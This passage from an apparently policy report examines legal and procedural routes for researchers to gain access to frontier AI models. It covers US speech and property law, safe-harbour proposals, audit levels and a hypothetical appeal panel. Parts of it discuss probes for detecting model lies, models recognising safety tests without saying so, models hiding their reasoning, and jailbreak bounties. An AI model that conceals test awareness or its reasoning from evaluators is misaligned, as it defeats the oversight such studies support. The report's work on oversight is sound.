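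The lie detectors also generalised poorly. With the most data and access, they averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other types. More access sometimes made them worse, possibly because they had learned details specific to the first type. A developer could cite this to argue that activations are less useful than researchers claim. The researchers could answer that the fault may lie in these particular probes, since the paper's results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with given resources. The results don't establish how much data can make up for less access in general, but a reviewer could ask which of the three tasks a refused project most resembles.

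### Compelled speech

An American law that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, so it has to satisfy the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that the outcome can depend on which of three tests the court applies.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that dictate the content of speech, and such laws rarely survive because the government must show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts usually apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The easiest test for the government to meet comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Under *Zauderer*, a state can require businesses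 to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The case concerned a lawyer's advertisement that promised clients would owe no fees if they lost but did not mention that they might owe costs.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, blocked a law requiring social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, racism and misinformation. The lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies take positions on controversial subjects in their reports. It suggested that a state could still require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

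Sokhansanj and Arnold see a possible pattern in such cases, in which courts seem more comfortable with laws that make a company describe how its product works than with laws that make it judge the product. On that reading, a state could probably make a developer publish how many researchers applied for access and how many it refused, but would have more trouble making it say whether those refusals had endangered the public. The pattern is not a formal rule, and courts have also struck down mandatory warnings about chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger.

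*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) bears directly on requirements to give written reasons. Florida and Texas had passed laws that restricted how large platforms moderated posts and made them explain individual removals. Texas also required an internal appeals procedure. The Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts because they had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. Citing *Zauderer*, it told them to decide whether the duty to explain would unduly burden the platforms' expression.

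Platforms remove enormous numbers of posts, and the Court regarded choosing what to include in a feed as expression. A developer that refuses the university team's application is deciding whether to give access to its product, and it handles far fewer requests for activations than a platform handles posts. A duty to explain those refusals should therefore be easier to defend. For credit programmes that receive thousands of applications, the developer could make the same argument about burden as the platforms, so a law that accepted a short standard explanation would be safer.

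### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

California's AB 2013 is the first major test of these rules for AI developers. Since 1 January 2026, it has required them to disclose information on 12 topics about their training data, including its sources and amount, any licences and whether it contains personal information. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the law as modest on its face. xAI sued to block it, claiming that it compelled speech, took trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow.

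Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction in March. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they would help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really aimed at bias in training data. He was inclined to consider the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he thought the case was too different from the misleading advertisements in *Zauderer*, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He thought it was too early to say whether California had demanded more than it needed. Sokhansanj and Arnold note his warning that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case developed.

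The trade secret claim failed at this stage because xAI had not shown that its own data were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. The same weakness could undermine a developer's objection to researcher access if the developer claims that an entire category of material is secret without identifying the specific secret a judge should protect.

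The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to Popular AI. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the district court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling for California would leave the constitutional claims to be argued in full.

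The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports California. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. This argument is the best answer to xAI on principle, because the First Amendment also protects the public's interest in receiving information. However, it does not answer Judge Forrest's question. A legislature could also abuse an unlimited power to demand information by using it against companies it disliked.

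A victory for California would help researchers only modestly. OpenAI's published summary groups its data by broad source, such as public material, partnerships and information from users, and says collection began around 2018. A researcher who suspects that a model was trained on the questions in a medical exam could not confirm it from that summary.

### Admitting a tester instead of publishing information

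A law that lets the university team study a model's activations would not require the developer to publish anything. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), law schools objected to a statute that withheld federal funds from universities unless they gave military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court held that the statute regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech, even if they had to send a few emails to arrange the recruiters' visits. A developer could similarly set up an account for the team without endorsing its research.

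The developer might reply that a model's answers are the developer's own speech, and that the research team would force it to produce answers it had chosen to suppress. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat it that way at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. Even if it is protected, the developer's argument would be weaker here than against a law that made it offer an unrestricted model to the public, because the team would receive the answers privately and know that the developer disapproved of them.

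Property law could be a bigger obstacle to admitting testers. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that gave union organisers the right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was automatically a taking, however small the farmers' loss. xAI relied on *Cedar Point* in its challenge to AB 2013, although that law does not give anyone a right to enter xAI's property.

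A right for embedded evaluators to work in a developer's offices would be much more like the organisers' right to enter a farm in *Cedar Point*. Remote access is harder to classify, because the team would use the developer's servers without occupying a building. The Court also distinguished businesses that are already open to the public, which would help a researcher who wanted only the API available to every customer. It also accepted that the government can often require inspections as a condition of a licence or another benefit. The university team's right would fit that exception better if the team's tests served a safety inspection scheme than if the team could study any question it liked. No court appears to have applied *Cedar Point* to remote testing of an AI model.

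### Why constitutional due process does not bind a developer

The Fourteenth Amendment requires due process only from the state, so it does not guarantee a hearing to a researcher suspended by a private company. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company cut off a customer without the notice and hearing she said she was owed. The Supreme Court rejected her claim even though the state heavily regulated the company and might have given it a monopoly.

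*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) resembles a researcher's dispute even more closely. A private non-profit that ran New York's public access television channels suspended two producers after broadcasting their film criticising it. The producers claimed this violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was not part of the state, because governments had not traditionally been the only ones to run such channels. Developing AI models is even less of a traditional government function, so a developer that closes a researcher's account after a critical paper does not violate the researcher's constitutional rights. The answer could differ if officials compelled the developer to close the account.

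The best argument against this result is that a few companies now control research that matters to everyone. *Jackson* makes that argument difficult to win under the Constitution, since even a monopoly over electricity would not have been enough. But state law can impose duties that the Constitution does not. California's courts have long required some powerful private organisations to follow a fair procedure before excluding people. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance* (2000), an insurer removed a doctor from its list of preferred physicians without giving a reason, as his contract allowed. The state's Supreme Court held that the contract could not take away his right to a fair procedure if the insurer was so powerful that removal significantly impaired a competent doctor's ability to practise.

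OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so a suspended researcher could try to rely on *Potvin*. An organisation whose income comes from testing frontier models would have the best case, particularly if it would lose most of its clients without access to one developer's models. An academic who could study another company's model instead would probably fail. *Potvin* is less useful to an applicant seeking activations for the first time, because it concerned someone the insurer had already admitted. No court appears to have applied the rule to an AI developer.

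A statute could remove this uncertainty. Legislatures often require private companies to explain their decisions. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an application must give the applicant specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them. The lender can still refuse the loan. Congress or a state could impose a similar duty on developers without treating them as part of the government. A developer might challenge the duty as compelled speech, but would struggle to show that a statement such as "your laboratory lacks encrypted storage" is controversial.

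## Proposals for written reasons and an independent appeal

The law gives most refused researchers no appeal, so several groups have asked developers or legislators to create one. The most detailed proposal is still that of Longpre and colleagues, published in March 2024, which asked developers for two voluntary promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue people for good-faith research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts. It would also have an independent party review applications for access, and would hear appeals from researchers it had suspended. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter that month calling for such protections.

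### What the two safe harbours would change

The two hypothetical researchers from the discussion of lawsuits would benefit very differently from these proposals. The subscriber lost a chatbot account because they had tested phishing emails. The applicant asked for a model's activations and received a one-line rejection.

Under the model wording for the legal safe harbour, the developer promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its rules for reporting flaws. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the work. Researchers must report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and leave other people's data alone. The safe harbour would stop the developer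 from suing the subscriber over the phishing tests, but it would not require the developer to reopen the account, and it would not help the applicant, who has not yet tested anything.

Longpre and colleagues think the developer must not be the only judge of good faith. If the developer claimed that the subscriber was a fraudster, the subscriber could show a court the research plan and the record of what they reported. But a developer can waive only its own claims and cannot stop a prosecutor. Testing whether an image generator produces illegal pictures, for example, might also require protection from the government.

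The technical safe harbour could work in two ways. In the first, the developer lets universities, public bodies and non-profits approve researchers' accounts. Each institution receives its own API keys and is responsible for any misuse traced to them. The paper suggests that the US National AI Research Resource could help choose the institutions, but acknowledges that the arrangement would achieve little if developers accepted only a few partners. A developer can also let someone else choose the researchers and still rule out the research. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the Resource's credits pay for evaluations of Claude.

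In the second version, the developer still decides, but it publishes its criteria, answers within a set time and gives reasons for each decision. The applicant could then have those reasons reviewed, if they referred to the criteria, but would not necessarily get the activations. Longpre and colleagues call their technical safe harbour a "precondition" for wider participation if companies offer deeper access, but they do not ask companies to offer any particular depth of access.

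Under the procedure for suspensions, researchers register a project in advance, giving their affiliation, API key, colleagues, timetable and any forbidden topics they intend to test. The developer's staff check the registration when its systems flag an account. They ask whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts fit the stated plan, and whether there is evidence that the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.

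If the subscriber had registered a study of phishing emails for March to June, a flag in April for such an email would match the plan, but a request in July for software that steals passwords would not. The developer could still suspend a registered researcher, but it would have to explain its concerns to the institution or the project's supervisor. The researcher could then appeal, "ideally" to an independent reviewer, under published criteria and a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The developer would reinstate anyone it had penalised for good-faith research.

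The word "ideally" weakens the proposal significantly, because a developer could follow much of this procedure while deciding every appeal itself. The affiliation check would also disadvantage some of the people the paper set out to protect. Reid Southen, the artist and co-author whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended, is listed without an institution. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needs a fuller response to counterarguments and more evidence on its effects. A trial could at least measure how many suspensions reviewers overturned and how many approved researchers later misused their access.

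### What developers have adopted

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief, reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research, though three offered some protection beyond conventional security research.

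OpenAI made the clearest change by extending its safe harbour, as mentioned earlier. After the 2024 paper appeared, Anthropic started paying researchers for new jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous topics, though the paper may not have prompted this. Cohere allowed people to attack its models if they reported the results, but it did not explicitly promise not to sue them.

The broadest commitment since then is the promise in the EU's code of practice not to retaliate against evaluators who have been granted access. No developer is publicly known to have adopted the full technical safe harbour, which includes independent review of both applications and suspensions.

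### Proposals that stop short of an appeal

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who also worked on the 2024 paper, took the idea to Congress in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act contained a safe harbour for research on social media. They thought it probably excluded services such as OpenAI's API, and asked Congress to extend it to research on those services. They also wanted companies to share basic information about their AI platforms, and the Defense Department to reward people who found unsafe behaviour in models it used.

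These measures could protect the subscriber from a lawsuit, but the memo does not propose written reasons or an appeal for either researcher. A voluntary scheme may also spread slowly, since several companies told its authors that they would not change their practices until the government compelled them. The memo is less persuasive when it claims that safety testing adds no safety risk. That may be nearly true of prompts that any customer can send, but a copy of a model's weights creates a new opportunity for theft.

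The Stanford brief recommended impartial review of applications, and review of exemptions either in advance or at least after an unfair suspension. It also urged legislators to require safe harbours if companies would not adopt them. Longpre, Kapoor and Klyman helped write all three publications, so the FAS memo and the brief show how the proposal developed more than independent support for it.

Older proposals are better suited to the applicant than a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2022 suggestion from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models for a review board that would consider requests for deeper access. It would assess the depth of access as well as the researcher's good faith. In 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* recommended a special API for research, a proposal that Longpre and colleagues describe as including independent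 review.

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that each developer publish a "Responsible Access Policy" stating who may have which kind of access, and when the developer will grant or withdraw it. The developer would first test what people could do with each kind of access. If it found that fine-tuning made its model much better at writing malware, for example, it might let trusted researchers fine-tune the model but give the public only a chat window.

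The policy would define terms such as "research organisation" precisely and name the groups responsible for decisions. For a decision about a whole class of users, the developer might write a detailed report, explaining what would change its decision, and publish a shorter version. If the developer reported that university teams could study activations once it had a secure remote system, an applicant could ask whether the system was ready. But the proposal covers groups of users, so an individual would still receive no reasons for their own rejection and could not appeal to anyone outside the developer.

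The Federation of American Scientists revisited access rules in October 2026, after the White House created its secret list of trusted partners. A memo that appears with the federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology take public comment and then publish criteria for joining the list. Candidates would have to show that they had contributed to critical infrastructure, had a specific use for early access, could secure the model, and would log how they used it. Their public benefit would have to match their commercial advantage, and a business relationship with the developer could not be the basis for selection.

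The memo estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million and under $1 million a year for revisions. Published criteria would let the researcher who studies attacks on hospital computers, for instance, judge whether an application had a realistic chance. But the memo is written mainly for infrastructure companies, and an academic might struggle to prove a past contribution to the sector. It also proposes no appeal for candidates whom officials reject.

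### AI Assurance Levels and disputes over audits

Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to resolve disputes about access during an audit. They defined four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confidently an auditor can assess a company's safety and security. Unlike the access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for evaluations, these levels also cover records, staff and the possibility that the company is lying. The costs and dates below are Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates from January 2026.

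| Level | Main access | Time needed | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, raw reasoning, and some internal information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Limited model internals, log samples, safety records and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
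| 3, high | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records, weights, training data, and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model could reliably help with new cyberattacks, but it would have to trust much of what the company told it. A level 4 auditor would try to detect even a fairly small secret training run. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The later dates depended on early investment, so they are not predictions that audits would reach those levels without it.

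If the auditor and company disagreed about access, an independent mediator would try to settle the dispute quickly. If the company refused access without adequate justification, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, treating the refusal as a reason to doubt the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing. The comparison supports a cautious version of the idea, because accountants who cannot get enough evidence generally qualify their opinion or decline to give one rather than assume the accounts are false.

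This procedure would help an auditor whose requests were refused, but not the applicant, who is not conducting an audit. The levels also combine white-box access with a multiyear examination of the whole company, whereas the applicant wants one measurement from one model. But a reviewer could still use the adverse inference. If a developer announced that its model never hid its reasoning and refused every test of that claim, the reviewer could state publicly that outsiders had been unable to verify the claim.

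The following table separates what each proposal would give a researcher from what it would give an auditor or a group of users.

| Proposal | Protection from punishment | Written reasons | Independent decision or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Yes, from lawsuits and account penalties | Yes, for applications | Independent review of applications; an appeal after suspension, ideally independent |
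| Klyman and colleagues, FAS memo | Yes, from legal claims | No | No |
| Klyman and colleagues, Stanford brief | Yes, from lawsuits and account penalties | Not specified | Impartial review of applications and suspensions |
| Kembery and Reed | No | Published explanations for decisions about groups | No |
| Brundage and colleagues | Targeted safe harbours | Refusals to auditors need adequate justification | Independent mediation for auditors |
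| Federation of American Scientists, 2026 memo | No | Published criteria only | No |

### How an independent body decides access to clinical trial data

Drug companies have faced similar demands from outside researchers, and some have let others decide whether to grant them. In 2014 Johnson & Johnson agreed to let the Yale University Open Data Access Project (YODA) make the final decision on requests for data from its drug trials. A researcher submits a proposal explaining the scientific question and the data needed. YODA reviews it, while the company checks whether it holds the data and can share them without identifying patients. If YODA approves the request, the researcher signs an agreement and analyses the data in a secure system.

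YODA approves most of the requests it receives, according to its published figures. Access usually takes months, partly because lawyers for the researcher's university must agree to the terms. The high approval rate suggests that the company's loss of control has not led to constant conflict. The rate could also be high because people with weak proposals do not apply, so an AI developer cannot use it to predict how often a panel would overrule its decisions.

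An earlier YODA project showed that this kind of access can produce results a company would not welcome. Medtronic gave Yale its data on a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery, and Yale commissioned two separate reviews. In 2013 the reviewers reported that the product had little or no advantage over a bone graft. A company choosing its own analysts could have picked people less likely to report this finding.

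Under YODA, an independent body makes the first decision rather than hearing appeals against the company's. This avoids asking a company to admit a mistake, but it sends every request to the outside body. That might work for white-box research, which few teams can do, but not for AI credit programmes with thousands of applicants a month.

Models also differ from trial data, which stay the same after the trial ends and can serve many researchers from one secure copy. Each experiment on a model may need expensive computers and help from the developer's engineers, and the developer can replace the model before the work is finished. Medical research carries serious risks to patients' privacy, but a thief could use a stolen model to carry out tasks, which a trial dataset cannot do. An AI panel would therefore need more security expertise than YODA and a way to keep the model available.

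Longpre and colleagues cited another precedent, the University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for Meta's social media data, which shows that a company can let a university manage access. But much of that data came from research on the 2020 US election, in which Meta's staff handled the raw data while outside academics helped design the studies. Michael Wagner, who observed that project, called it "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023. AI researchers would likewise still depend on the company if an intermediary could approve them but could not make the company supply what they need.

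### A worked appeal over white-box access

The appeal below is hypothetical. It assumes that a law or an advance agreement lets an independent panel order access to models a developer has already released. Under the assumed rule, the developer must give access for a non-commercial safety study unless doing so would impose an unreasonable burden or create a serious risk that reasonable safeguards cannot control.

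A university team wants to know whether a model recognises safety tests without saying so. It asks for 60 days of access to read the model's activations at every layer while the model answers 5,000 prompts. The team explains that the model's text might not show that it has recognised a test, and attaches a security plan.

| Day | Step | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team applies | No case begins |
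| 30 | The developer must answer with reasons | Silence counts as a refusal |
| 44 | The team must appeal | The refusal stands |
| 58 | The developer must file its evidence | The panel decides without it |
| 88 | The panel must decide | A reserve panel member decides within a week |
| 102 | Access must begin | The panel can seek enforcement |

The developer gives three written reasons for refusing access. It says the activations could help someone copy the model, the university's storage is not secure enough, and its own engineers do not have time to help. The research team can answer each one.

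If a developer mentioned only the storage, the team might spend three months improving it, apply again and only then learn about the theft risk. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a paper on explanations for denied requests, warns of this problem for people refused public benefits. It recommends giving every reason, or at least disclosing that there is more than one. It also warns that in computer security, a full explanation can help an attacker probe the rules. The developer could therefore tell the team that theft was a concern and give the technical details only to the panel.

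The developer sends the panel confidential evidence from an internal experiment in which an engineer used two million activation records to reconstruct part of the model. The panel's security expert examines it, and the team receives a summary stating that the danger grows with the number of records someone can take away. The team replies that it can do the analysis on the developer's servers without exporting any records. The summary keeps the engineer's method secret but gives the team enough information to propose this safer experiment.

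Courts have disagreed about how much protection such evidence needs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) discusses disputes over TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to make the program's owner give the source code to Chubbs, a murder defendant. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court required disclosure under a protective order, but the two sides then fought over the format and terms of access. A panel could avoid some of the delay such disputes cause by publishing a standard confidentiality agreement before the first appeal.

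The appeal panel would consist of a researcher who studies models' internals, a security engineer and a lawyer. An administrator would choose them at random from a list, after removing anyone with a recent financial connection to either side. The developer would have to prove that granting access is dangerous, because it holds the evidence. The research team would have to show that its question requires the model's activations, since only the team can explain its method.

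The panel accepts that exporting activations from every layer would be risky, but finds that this doesn't justify refusing the study. It allows the team remote access to the layer closest to the output, which gave most of the benefit in Goyal, Cen and Ho's lie-detection tests. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested may depend on different layers, so the team can return with its first results and ask for access to more of them.

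The team may take away summary scores and charts, but not activations. Its credentials expire after 60 days, and it must follow other safeguards from RUSI's list for secure access. The developer can record how much data leaves the system but cannot read the prompts until the experiment ends, so it cannot use them to train the model to pass the test. The panel also limits help from the developer's engineers to 40 hours. The team gets less than it requested but can begin to answer its question.

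### Where the appeal could fail

The most obvious problem is delay. Access begins on day 102 even if everyone meets the deadlines, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. The procedure would therefore need to require the developer to preserve the requested version from day 0. If a researcher suspects a danger to the public, one panel member could decide within ten days whether to allow some black-box tests immediately. Longpre and colleagues suggest 30 days for suspension appeals. That limit would suit appeals over banned accounts, where the evidence is usually a log of prompts, better than disputes over the theft of a model.

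Capture of the panel is harder to prevent, because few people understand both how frontier models work internally and how to secure the computers that run them, and many of those people have worked for a developer or hope to. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. Selecting panel members at random would take that choice away from developers, and the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for auditors could apply to panel members too.

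Money could still influence the panel. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that small assessors can become financially dependent on the companies they assess, and proposes paying them from a pooled fund. The appeal panel could use such a fund, with larger developers paying a fixed annual charge whether they win or lose their appeals. Another FAS memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), proposes a clearinghouse that would assign auditors neutrally. A similar body could run the random selection.

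Researchers could also capture the panel. An academic who approves another team's request sets a precedent for their own next application, and may underestimate a danger whose consequences they would not bear. The panel includes a security engineer partly to guard against this. Publishing each decision, with the secrets removed, would let both sides see whether certain members always voted the same way.

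AI Frontiers prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because insurers could lose money if they misjudged a model's safety. An insurer might demand the same activations before setting its price. But it would have little reason to let the team study them or publish the results, so insurance could improve oversight without giving refused researchers an appeal.

Some applicants would abuse the procedure. A competitor might pose as a safety researcher to learn how a model works, or one person might submit dozens of nearly identical requests. A single panel member could dismiss a case that had no research plan or did not meet the eligibility rules. The panel could charge a small fee, waive it for people who could not pay, and refund it if the appeal had a reasonable basis. The panel should not hear appeals over ordinary credit awards, which are too small to justify a hearing.

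The cost would be manageable if the number of appeals stayed small. If three members each worked four days on an appeal at $1,500 a day, their time would cost $18,000. Another $7,000 for administration would bring the total to $25,000, and 40 appeals a year would cost $1 million. These figures are assumed, and they exclude the developer's computers and engineers, which could cost much more. The panel's own yearly budget would be about the price of one level 2 audit, as estimated by Brundage and colleagues, but it would soon exceed that if lawyers turned every appeal into a trial.

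A developer could also ignore the decision, as platforms can ignore the non-binding decisions of dispute bodies under the EU's Digital Services Act. A voluntary panel could publish the refusal and draw an adverse inference about the claim the team wanted to test. That might embarrass a developer that relies on public trust, but outsiders can count on little, since the evaluators who signed the public letter still had to ask for protection from retaliation.

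The developer could make the panel's decision enforceable by agreeing in advance to binding arbitration and giving rejected applicants the right to enforce the award. Courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. Johnson & Johnson also committed in advance, giving YODA the final decision before knowing which requests would arrive. Alternatively, legislation could let the panel ask a court to order compliance and impose a daily penalty, like the one the FRONTIER Act would create for developers that obstruct licensed verifiers. Without such an agreement or law, the panel could rule for the university team on day 88 and the developer could still be withholding the activations on day 102.
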